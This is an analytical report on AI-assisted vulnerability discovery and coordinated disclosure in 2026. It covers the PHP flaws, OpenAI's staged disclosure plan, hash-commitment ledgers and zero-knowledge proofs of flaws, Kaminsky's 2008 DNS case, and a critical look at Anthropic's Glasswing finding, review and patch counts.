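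Calif began its own audit on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that combines the company's models with human expert review to help open-source maintainers. It found the first flaw within days using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported a working attack to the PHP team on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz's report followed on 24 August, and OpenAI credits Wiz with finding both flaws independently.

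The teams worked separately but shared some tools. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, reports that Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own Wiz Atlas. Calif said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. The secret was therefore hard to keep from the start, because an attacker could use the same model and read the same old bug reports.

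From 11 August the fix was the top priority for everyone at the PHP Foundation who worked on security, eventually through weekends and around the clock. Others joined them before the release:

- Network and hosting firms, including Cloudflare, Akamai, Fastly and Amazon's AWS, helped prepare protections for customers who could not patch immediately.
- OpenAI and its partners brought in the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign governments, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.
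- Linux distributors received the patches in advance.

The team planned to publish on 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE identifiers began circulating online with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). The team rescheduled the release for a day earlier. Its notice gave the new date and hour, the number of flaws and the correct score, 9.2 for each, but left out the affected versions and technical details. The team reserved the right to release earlier still if details came out or attacks began.

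Website owners could not do much with so little information. The Drupal project, whose publishing software runs on PHP, advised them in *Critical PHP update on Wednesday, October 21, 2026 (14:00 UTC)* (2026) to set aside time for the update. But the EU's CERT-EU and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline, Constantin reported. Many sites went offline before the update was available. Schneier had worried about notices that omit severity, but this one included it and still caused great alarm, probably with good reason.

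The patch came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, twenty minutes ahead of the new schedule, according to an ENISA statement quoted in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Supposed proofs of concept were already circulating, but the foundation's team had not found a working attack. PHP published advisories with full technical details along with the patch, and Calif and Wiz published their own accounts the same day; none of them held back the explanation to give users time to install the fix.

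In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) judged that the process was in some ways a model for cooperation but broke down when it mattered most. That seems a little harsh. The participants kept the details quiet for ten weeks while three teams of finders and a growing list of companies and governments knew about them, and the leak brought the release forward by one day. But losing that day mattered to the people who had to act on the release, including Ondřej Surý, a volunteer who prepared installable packages for the new date.

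A deadline of 30 days after Calif's report would have fallen on 10 September, almost six weeks before the patch was ready, even though several people were working on it full time.

After the October patch, the PHP team advised users to switch off one setting because of a related flaw, which could occur only under an unusual combination of settings and code. This time the team published the workaround first and promised the full advisory with the next regular release.

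### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a standard process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on what it and its partners had just done. Zorz describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also point frontier models at the fix to look for ways around it and for similar flaws.
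2. Affected organisations get a head start. A Linux distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, while a security company writes filters to block attacks.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan have settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

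Whether an organisation should be told early depends on whether it protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each participant gets only the details its job requires, such as a list of warning signs to look for in network logs or a working proof of concept. The maintainers make the final decision on who is told first.

A good reason to give maintainers that power is that the other parties have something to sell. A security company that learns of a flaw early can offer protection on the day it becomes public, and in its account of the PHP flaws, Wiz directs its customers to detection tools that were already in place. OpenAI says it would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, but a maintainer has less to gain from favouring one of them.

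The weakness is that deciding who gets early access can be hard. The PHP security team spent months unable to choose a fix, even though the PHP Foundation has paid staff. A lone volunteer who has never dealt with a hosting company would probably accept whatever list the finder suggested. Maintainers also have less control over publication than over early access, because OpenAI's disclosure policy allows the company to publish without their agreement in some circumstances.

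The plan widens the circle late because every extra participant is another possible leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the secret in any week, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^(organisations × weeks).

If ten organisations must keep a secret for ten weeks, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent. With a hundred organisations, it rises to 63 percent. If those hundred learn the secret only in the final week, the chance falls back to about 10 percent, but most of them get one week to prepare instead of ten.

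OpenAI plans to revisit the timeline if attackers start using the flaw, if details leak, if a public patch reveals too much, or if slow repairs increase the risk to users. The plan doesn't set the length of the disclosure window. OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long it should be, how to balance wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer get security updates. PHP handled this last problem by writing minimal fixes for three unsupported versions. OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to get back into systems they own or manage to patch them.

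### A public fix reveals the flaw

Staged release depends on a period when defenders know more than attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can now turn public clues into working attacks, and that this makes embargoes less effective in open-source projects.

His example is cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for programs written in OCaml. He says probes arrived about ten minutes after the fix became public. A probe only checks whether a machine is vulnerable, so the timing doesn't show that anyone broke in or that a model wrote the probes. This is also only one case, but hardly anyone who updates a server by hand will do it within ten minutes.

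Other evidence suggests that building an attack has become much faster. Tzadik and colleagues say frontier models let them develop and adapt working attacks on several PHP applications in hours. They already understood the flaws, so this doesn't measure how long a stranger starting from the patch would need. But the difficulty of building attacks is what protected users in 2004, when Esser could withhold his attack code and expect few people to write their own.

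Open-source projects are especially exposed because they do so much of their work in public. A maintainer often adds a fix to the public source code before building a version that users can install. Until that version is ready, attackers can read the fix, but most users can't install it. A bug report that looks harmless can give attackers clues even earlier. Calif says it found the PHP flaw after asking the right questions about Esser's old findings, and anyone could have asked the same questions.

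Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing software faster. Faster releases would shorten the delay between the public fix and the installable version, and a project can eliminate that delay by preparing both in private and publishing them together. Faster releases do less about the time users take to install an update. To cover that time, users need automatic updates or filters that network firms have put in place beforehand. Filters are only a stopgap. PHP's advisory likewise warned that the settings it listed would reduce the risk, but that only updating was a complete solution.

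Writing patches faster is riskier. PHP's developers hesitated partly because a bad fix could break a large part of the web, and administrators who have been through a bad update may put off the next one. Extra private testing reduces that risk but lengthens the embargo, during which someone else may find the flaw or a participant may leak it. The PHP embargo held for ten weeks, so secrecy can still work before a fix is public, though it is much less useful afterwards.

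Most projects can't get the help PHP had. Cloudflare and Amazon are unlikely to prepare filters for a library like cohttp before a release. Its maintainers can still build the new version in private, publish it at the same time as the source code, and explain the vulnerability, since the patch reveals it anyway.

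## How can outsiders check a claim while the details are secret?

Before a patch or write-up comes out, the public usually has only the finder's word that a flaw is real, as website owners did before the PHP release. To support the claim without making the flaw public, the finder can publish a fingerprint of the secret report, publish a mathematical proof about the flaw, or show the flaw privately to experts whom others trust.

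### Fingerprints of a secret report

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that looks random. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one letter of the file completely changes the string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

To make a hash commitment, the finder writes her report, computes its hash and posts only the hash. When she publishes the report months later, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hash she posted. If they match, she already had this report when she posted the hash.

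One of the two properties cryptographers want from a commitment is binding, which means that the researcher can't swap the report for another one afterwards. To cheat, she would need two different documents with the same hash. With SHA-3-512, the function Anthropic uses, the best known general method of finding such a pair takes about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. SHA-1 is a poor choice because a shortcut found in 2005 finds such pairs faster than the general method.

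Hiding means the hash doesn't reveal the report, and a hash function can't guarantee this by itself. Suppose a company commits to the sentence "We have broken" followed by the name of one of fifty common algorithms. A stranger can hash all fifty possible sentences and find the match in well under a second. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and to reveal the string along with the report. With 128 random bits, the stranger would have to try up to 2^128 versions of each sentence.

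### Anthropic's ledger

Each entry in Anthropic's public ledger is a SHA-3-512 hash of the details of one finding, and on 2 November 2026 there were 7,349 entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to reproduce a hash. The committed document is a text file with its fields in a fixed order and no spaces between them, since one stray space would change the result. It contains:

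- the finding's identifier, title and bug class, and the times of its creation and discovery
- the project, the version of the code and the location of the flaw
- the severity ratings from Claude and from the outside security firm
- the description, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the flaw
- a separate hash of the proof of concept.

The list doesn't include a random string. A full record is probably safe without one, because nobody could guess several paragraphs of description word for word. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if it lacks the information when it computes the hash, and a sparse record would be easier to guess. Adding a random string would remove the doubt with little extra work.

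Readers learn more about each finding as it moves towards publication. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a commitment date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the identifier, the project and the bug class, with a link to a page where readers can download the committed document and check its hash.

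Anthropic says it never removes a hash. If it retracts a finding, learns that the bug was already known, or edits the details so that the hash changes, it marks the old entry as withdrawn but leaves the hash and date in place. It also strikes the entry through if the finding was still secret. Keeping these entries guards against an old trick in which someone posts hashes of a hundred different predictions and later reveals only the one that came true. If the other 99 hashes stay on view, readers can see that they were never explained and have reason to be suspicious. However, if Anthropic reverses the publication of a finding, it also withholds the committed document, so only readers who saved a copy can still check it.

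A matching hash proves that the document existed, unchanged, by the day its hash became public. That day may be later than the ledger's "Date committed", which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the days when the hash was computed and first listed. An independent date requires evidence from outside the company, such as an archived copy of the page. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list on 23 May that Anthropic had linked to the new dashboard the day before. The ledger alone therefore can't prove that Anthropic had any finding before 22 May 2026, although it covers discoveries from November 2025 onwards.

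The date is useful if two finders claim the same bug, or if someone suspects a developer of reading a published fix and calling the flaw its own discovery. It doesn't prove that the finding is true, because a report of an imaginary bug can also be hashed. Anthropic sends many reports straight to maintainers, so some entries have no outside reviewer, and a security firm's rating appears only if a firm has reviewed the finding.

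The ledger can't show that the list is complete either. Anthropic lists the findings it has reported or plans to report, so readers can't tell from the ledger how many of the model's other ideas were wrong.

### Proving a claim without explaining it

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. She wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and holds them out again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours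 differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Software can produce similar proofs about a computer program, without the back and forth. The security company Trail of Bits gives a small example in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Someone runs a program that adds two secret numbers, 2 and 3, and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Readers can check the proof but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. To prove a vulnerability, a finder would replace the addition program with one that tests an attack, and the two numbers with the attack itself.

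Google Quantum AI used such a proof in March 2026 for a result about quantum computers that humans, not AI, had found. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, a method from 1994, to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much of the web's traffic, so defenders want to know how large a machine that would take. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do it in minutes. The previous estimate was nearly 20 times as high.

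The researchers kept the circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations, secret. But an alarming estimate without evidence could also do harm. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so unsupported claims about breaking it can amount to an attack.

### What Google proved

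The proof covers the step of the attack that takes the most computation, adding two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses. A public program took the secret circuit, tested it on 9,024 additions and counted the resources it needed. The proof shows that one circuit got all the additions right with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of many physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. A second circuit needs more qubits but fewer gates.

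The team couldn't pick easy tests, because the program generated them from the circuit itself. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs would pass every test with a probability of at most

0.99^9,024 ≈ 2^−130.

This is too small for a cheat to succeed, even by trying a huge number of slightly different circuits in the hope of getting easier tests. Shor's algorithm still works well with an error rate of 1 percent.

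The cost of the whole attack follows from the cost of one addition. The attack needs 28 additions, each with 196,608 extra gates for looking up values in a table. For the second circuit, this gives

(2,100,000 + 196,608) × 28 ≈ 64 million gates,

which is within the 70 million that Babbush and colleagues announced.

Readers still have to accept some assumptions. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026), by a company that audits cryptographic software, notes that the proof covers only the addition step. The rest of the calculation uses published methods, which the company considers reasonable. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits also assumes that engineers can keep errors to about one in a thousand on a machine of that size, which nobody has demonstrated. The company also worries about the precedent, since outsiders can check only the claim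 the prover chose and can't study or improve the circuit.

It still advised its clients to use post-quantum cryptography in new systems, because switching too late could expose secrets permanently, which is worse than wasting some engineering work by switching too early. That seems right, so the proof could be useful even if it doesn't settle every question.

### A forged proof and an open replication

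The proof also depended on Google's software, which turned out to have bugs. In April, Trail of Bits produced a proof that a circuit needed no Toffoli gates, and Google's unpatched verifier accepted it. The circuit actually used almost six million. Google's program hadn't checked that the code for each operation was valid, and Trail of Bits found invalid codes that performed the operation without counting it. A second bug let the circuit reset qubits in a way that a real quantum circuit can't.

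Babbush and colleagues fixed the software and revised their paper, and Trail of Bits says the paper's scientific claims are unaffected. In its view, zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts towards compilers, programming languages and proof systems. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the testing program. A developer who also kept its testing program secret would be asking the public for much more trust.

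Better evidence came on 1 June, when the French researcher André Schrottenloher published similar circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), where anyone can inspect them.

| Circuit for one addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | At most 1,175 | At most 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | At most 1,425 | At most 2.1 million | No |
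| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6.0 million used | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | About 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | About 1.9 million | Yes |

The secret had lasted two months. Craig Gidney, the member of Google's team who found the original improvement, says in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team hadn't expected it to last the year, because one of the team's earlier papers, on a different algorithm, contained the key idea. He adds that announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, that a solution is easier to find once people know it exists, and that criminals can learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details. Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams to follow Google's example, but Gidney now thinks "We should just publish openly."

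### Why few finders use such proofs

Google's proof seems to have been unusual. Babbush and colleagues say that earlier work on proving vulnerabilities this way appears to have used already reported flaws to show that such proofs were possible.

One obstacle is that the finder needs a test that a program can carry out. This is fairly simple for the invented image library, because the program can run the library on the secret picture and check whether it writes past the end of its block of memory. A fair test is harder to write for an attack that involves several machines, or for a mathematical attack that is faster than expected but still too slow to run. Google dealt with a version of this problem by testing one step and calculating the rest.

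Generating the proof also takes a lot of computation, because the software has to account for every instruction the program executes. Google's programmers left out some safety checks, presumably to reduce that computation, and one of the omissions made the forgery possible.

A straightforward proof has to name its target, since readers need to know what the program tested. A company that wanted to keep a weak algorithm's name secret could try to prove that it had broken one algorithm on a list, but it would need a test for every algorithm on that list.

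This work is hardly worthwhile for an ordinary bug, since a patch may arrive within weeks. It is easier to justify for a weakness in a cryptographic design, because the design may take years to replace. But Gidney's objections apply there too, and they may be more serious when many people have models that can search for the same weakness.

### Convincing the sceptics in private

Showing the flaw to a few people the public trusts is much simpler. Dan Kaminsky did this in 2008, after finding a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as google.com into the numeric addresses of computers.

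MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes the attack. When a server looks up an address, an attacker can race to send a false answer before the real one arrives. The false answer must carry the right ID number out of about 65,000 possibilities. An attacker who loses the race normally has to wait, because the server stores the real answer and may not ask again for days. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking for names that didn't exist, such as 1.google.com and then 2.google.com. Each name started a new race, and winning one was enough to take over every address ending in google.com. The attack could take as little as ten seconds.

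Because the flaw was in the design of DNS, it affected almost all DNS software. Kaminsky and the main vendors met in secret in March and released their patches together on 8 July. He asked other researchers not to speculate about the details, which he planned to reveal at a conference on 6 August.

Many of them were annoyed. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security publicly doubted that there was much to the announcement. Another researcher, Dino Dai Zovi, thought that so much publicity with so few details looked like self-promotion. The patch caused trouble with some firewalls, and system administrators couldn't weigh that against a danger nobody would describe. In Joshua Davis's Wired feature *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web*, one administrator objects that people in his position can't tell their executives to "trust Dan".

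Two experts who had seen the details vouched for Kaminsky, according to McMillan (2008), in *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS*. One was Paul Vixie, whose organisation made the most widely used DNS software. The other, David Dagon of Georgia Tech, also argued that the world's DNS vendors would not all have issued patches at once for no reason, which outsiders could assess for themselves. The simultaneous patches were good evidence that something was wrong, but administrators couldn't judge from them how serious the problem was.

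On a conference call on 9 July, Kaminsky explained the flaw to Ptacek, Dai Zovi and the security analyst Rich Mogull, who first promised to keep it secret. Ptacek then withdrew his criticism and told McMillan, "He has the goods". Vixie knew more about DNS, but he had helped to organise the patch. Ptacek's endorsement probably carried more weight with doubters than Vixie's because Ptacek had to admit in public that he had been wrong.

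### Twelve days later

The German researcher Halvar Flake thought silence was doing more harm than good, and published a guess at how the attack worked. On 21 July, 12 days after the call, a full explanation appeared on Matasano's website. Ptacek had written it for release in August and said it was published early by accident. The company removed it quickly, but copies had already spread. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, pointed out that Ptacek's apology made things worse, because attackers could tell from it which of the many guesses online was right.

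Within days of the leak, the Metasploit project, which builds sample attacks for testing, released two that exploit this flaw. About a week after the leak, someone used Kaminsky's method on an AT&T server in Texas to send people to a fake Google page full of advertisements.

It isn't clear how much difference the leak made. Sotirov (2008), in *DNS "leak"*, objected to calling it a leak, because Flake had already worked out 95 percent of the attack and someone else would soon have corrected his one mistake. Either way, defenders had 13 days after the patch instead of the 29 Kaminsky had planned. When Kaminsky gave his talk, 30 to 40 percent of name servers were still vulnerable.

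A private briefing can settle questions that a hash or a zero-knowledge proof leaves open. The experts can watch the attack, ask what it would do to real systems and judge whether it is new. Everyone else has to rely on their verdict, and each person briefed might accidentally reveal the details. The security firms that review Anthropic's findings also see the full details, but Anthropic hires them. Their judgement may still be right, but a critic with nothing to gain would be more convincing.

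### Did a model really find it?

A maintainer can fix a bug without knowing whether a person or a model found it, but anyone using the bug as evidence of what a model can do needs to know, and this is hard to prove. Publishing a hash of a report makes it possible to check later that the text hasn't changed, but not who found the bug. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an attack works, but it would be just as valid if an engineer had written the attack by hand. An expert can read the logs of the model's work, but the developer supplies them. If the developer published a hash of the logs straight away, outsiders could detect later edits, but the developer could still have invented the logs before publishing the hash.

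Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a newer system that deals with part of the problem. It lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a response came from it. One purpose is to assure customers that nobody has secretly swapped in a cheaper model. A developer could use the same method to prove that its model had produced the text of a bug report.

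The overhead of proving inference has fallen sharply but is still high. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times. That may be acceptable for one important answer, but it would be a lot for an agent's whole search through a large program.

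A proof that covers only the final answer wouldn't show that the model found the bug. An engineer could find the bug, describe it in the prompt and ask the model to write it up, and the proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the developer would have to either disclose the prompt or prove that it contained no hints, and would also have to account for everything the model read while working.

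When researchers guide a model with well-chosen questions, as they did with Calif's PHP flaw, a proof could confirm what the model wrote in response but couldn't determine how much of the credit belonged to the people who knew what to ask, even if the record were complete and honest.

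## How many of the reported bugs are real, and how many get fixed?

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard showed 37,966 candidate findings, 6,009 that outside reviewers had judged valid, and 629 that maintainers had patched. Any of these could appear in a headline as the number of vulnerabilities AI has found, but the right one depends on how much evidence a bug needs before it counts.

### From a crash to a CVE record

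The evidence for a software bug builds up in steps, and each step leaves some questions unanswered. The table shows these steps for the invented image library.

| Evidence | In the image library | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A crash | A picture makes the program stop | The test setup may be at fault |
| A reproduced crash | Someone else gets the same crash from the same picture | Attackers may have no way to supply the picture |
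| Reachability | A stranger can send the picture to a program that opens it | The crash may only close the program |
| Exploitability | The picture makes the program run the attacker's code | The attack may work only with protections switched off |
| The maintainer's acceptance | The maintainer agrees that it is a security flaw | Nobody may have time to fix it |
| A patch | A new version compares the sizes | Users may not install it |
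| A CVE record | The flaw has a public identifier and description | The severity rating may be too high or too low |

Real bugs don't always follow this order. A maintainer may fix a crash without working out whether anyone could exploit it, or fix a serious flaw without requesting a CVE record. A model can also start before the first step, by suspecting a flaw from reading the code without causing a crash. Anthropic counts both crashes and suspected flaws as candidates.

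### What became of 112 Firefox reports

Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser in early 2026 shows how quickly the numbers can shrink. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe first asking Claude Opus 4.6 to find known flaws in old versions of the browser. It found a high percentage of them, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so the researchers moved on to the current version, where any new flaw would be a real discovery.

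After twenty minutes, the model reported a memory flaw in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it before the team sent it to Mozilla. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. After some discussion, a Mozilla researcher encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without checking each crash first.

The team eventually sent 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity. The team then asked Claude to turn the flaws into working attacks. It succeeded with two after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both attacks worked only in a test setup without the sandbox, which normally contains an attack on the browser.

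About one report in five was a vulnerability, but Mozilla still seems to have found the rest useful, since it fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148. Mozilla told the team it trusted the reports because they included minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and proposed patches. With these, engineers can reproduce a crash quickly and waste less time on reports that turn out to be ordinary bugs.

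Newer models have done much better. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Mythos also wrote an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the exploit to forge the certificate of a bank's website, making a fake site look genuine. The flaw has since been patched and assigned the identifier CVE-2026-5194.

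### Anthropic's counts in May and November

The dashboard covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects. It excludes vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing's partner companies found in their own code. Anthropic said in May that those companies had found more than ten thousand of high or critical severity. The May column below combines the dashboard's early counts with the report breakdown that Garrity gave in June.

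| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
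| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November the firms had reviewed 17 percent of the candidates, up from 8 percent in May. Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the bugs reported to them, up from 6 percent. But the number of unreviewed candidates also grew, from about 21,000 to nearly 32,000.

Coopersmith noted in May that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to the maintainer, not made public. "Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer has responded, possibly to reject the report. The dashboard therefore has no count of the reports that maintainers accepted as real vulnerabilities. The share acknowledged has fallen from 91 percent to 71 percent. Anthropic's glossary links the acknowledged count to the larger number of security reports that maintainers now receive.

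Firms confirmed 6,009 findings, about 4,100 more than the 1,862 that Anthropic reported after review. Some of the difference is probably duplicates, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs it hasn't yet reported because it lacks the capacity.

Holding bugs back can also waste the work of finding and checking them. In a September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) showed that 18 of the published findings had patches older than Anthropic's reports. He had earlier pointed to an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it.

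### What the 94.2 percent measures

The true positive rate among reviewed candidates may not hold for the rest, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings of critical and high severity, and a finding that the model rates as critical may come with better evidence than one it rates as low. Applying the rate to every candidate would give about 35,800 real vulnerabilities, but if only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the total would be about 21,800. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which figure is closer. Reviewing 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random, would show what share of them are real to within about five percentage points, and the firms have already reviewed 16 times that many.

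Anthropic made a more careful projection in May. Mythos had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical, and reviewers had confirmed that rating for 62.4 percent of those they checked. Anthropic multiplied the two figures to estimate nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This method applies the rate to findings of the same claimed severity, but it still assumes that reviewers would confirm the unchecked findings at the same rate.

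The rate also excludes the 63 percent of the 5,087 reports that went directly to maintainers without the outside review. These may contain false positives, according to the dashboard. In May, Anthropic said it sometimes sent reports directly when maintainers asked. In the November text, such requests are only one of the reasons for doing so.

Even among the reviewed findings, "valid" includes bugs that others had already reported, and bugs that the maintainer probably won't fix because they are in code that attackers can't normally reach or outside what the project promises to protect. Anthropic counts these as valid because the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report. It sensibly calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one, which makes 94.2 percent a poor headline figure.

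The recent rise in the rate also needs explaining. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counted roughly 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates and another 419 withdrawn, and questioned how the rate could have risen at the same time. Duplicates alone wouldn't lower the rate, because a second report of a real bug still counts as valid.

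The number of findings that the firms had reviewed but not confirmed fell between August and November, which is odd because new reviews can't reduce it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August and confirmed 4,576, which left 432 unconfirmed. By 2 November they had reviewed 1,368 more, yet the unconfirmed total was only 367. For at least 65 earlier findings, the firms must have changed their minds or settled a case they had left open, or Anthropic must have dropped the finding from the count.

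There may be a harmless explanation, such as a clean-up of duplicates. Anthropic says three other totals fell between October and November because it stopped counting many reported bugs that turned out to be duplicates of its own findings, and some that it had withdrawn. Its list of changes doesn't mention the reviewed or confirmed findings.

### How serious are the bugs?

Claude rates the severity of each finding before reviewers see it, and its ratings tend to be too high. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated as high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real, but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 1,094 (62% of those checked).

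The November dashboard compares the two sets of ratings for 1,868 findings. Claude and the firms chose the same level 88 percent of the time. When they differed, Claude gave the higher rating 169 times and the lower rating 56 times. They agreed least about the worst bugs. The firms rated 170 of the 302 findings that Claude called critical as critical too.

Of the findings that Claude rated high or critical in the November comparison, the firms also rated 96 percent high or critical. Selection may explain much of the large apparent improvement since May. The November comparison covers only reviewed findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes serious bugs when reporting, so findings that a firm rejected or marked down are less likely to be included.

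Maintainers disagree with Claude about severity far more often than the firms do. In September, Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers had put 51.3 percent there. Anthropic explains that many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude can't access when it rates a bug, so a bug that one project considers critical may be rated low by another. Garrity suspects that Claude is making a generic judgement, without instructions from someone who knows how to rate severity.

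Both explanations are plausible, and better records could show which matters more. A CVSS score combines answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the bug over the internet and whether they need a password. If the ledger included Claude's answers, readers could see which ones were wrong. Garrity asked for these answers in June and again in September.

The ratings affect more than publicity. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy for 2027, a maintainer can lose 15 days because of an inflated rating, unless the maintainer assesses the bug and objects.

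### What Anthropic has corrected

Complaints about missing records go back to February 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws. A member of a security mailing list looked up the three bugs Anthropic had described. He found what appeared to be the fixes in the projects' public code, but apparently no CVE records, and two of the fixes were not yet in a released version.

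Anthropic's ledger had similar gaps when it opened in May. Garrity found that every published finding in the ledger had a CVE record, but only 14 were linked to theirs. The ledger also left out CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only CVE Anthropic cited when it announced Project Glasswing.

Anthropic has corrected these examples. The November dashboard lists the FreeBSD flaw and CVE-2026-26980, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost whose missing identifier Garrity had pointed out. Other identifiers are absent, according to the dashboard, because the disclosure window is still open or the authority that assigned the identifier has yet to publish it. Anthropic also updates the ledger more regularly. It made no updates for more than three months after the launch, but updated the figures at the start of both October and November.

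Anthropic's November glossary still defines the severity ratings only as critical, high, medium or low, and its list of what each ledger record contains doesn't include the CVSS answers.

The counts of fixed bugs don't match either. In September, the dashboard showed 421 patched findings and the ledger showed 202. By November, the figures were 629 and 217. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, but part of it may come from the policy of waiting after a patch before publishing details, if the ledger marks a bug as fixed only after that wait.

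The difference has shaped the press coverage. VulnCheck and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) both used the lower figure. VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with 37,966 "reported findings", which is unfair to both Anthropic and the maintainers, because maintainers had received only 5,087 reports and couldn't fix bugs they hadn't been told about. The fixed share of those reports is 4 percent by the ledger's count and 12 percent by the dashboard's.

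Schneier (2026) had written in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* in June that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic expected readers to take it on trust. The mismatched totals partly support him, but they look more like careless bookkeeping than deception, since Anthropic published both sets of numbers itself. Garrity guesses that AI helped to compile the ledger and people didn't check it enough.

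### OpenSSL and the end of curl's bounty

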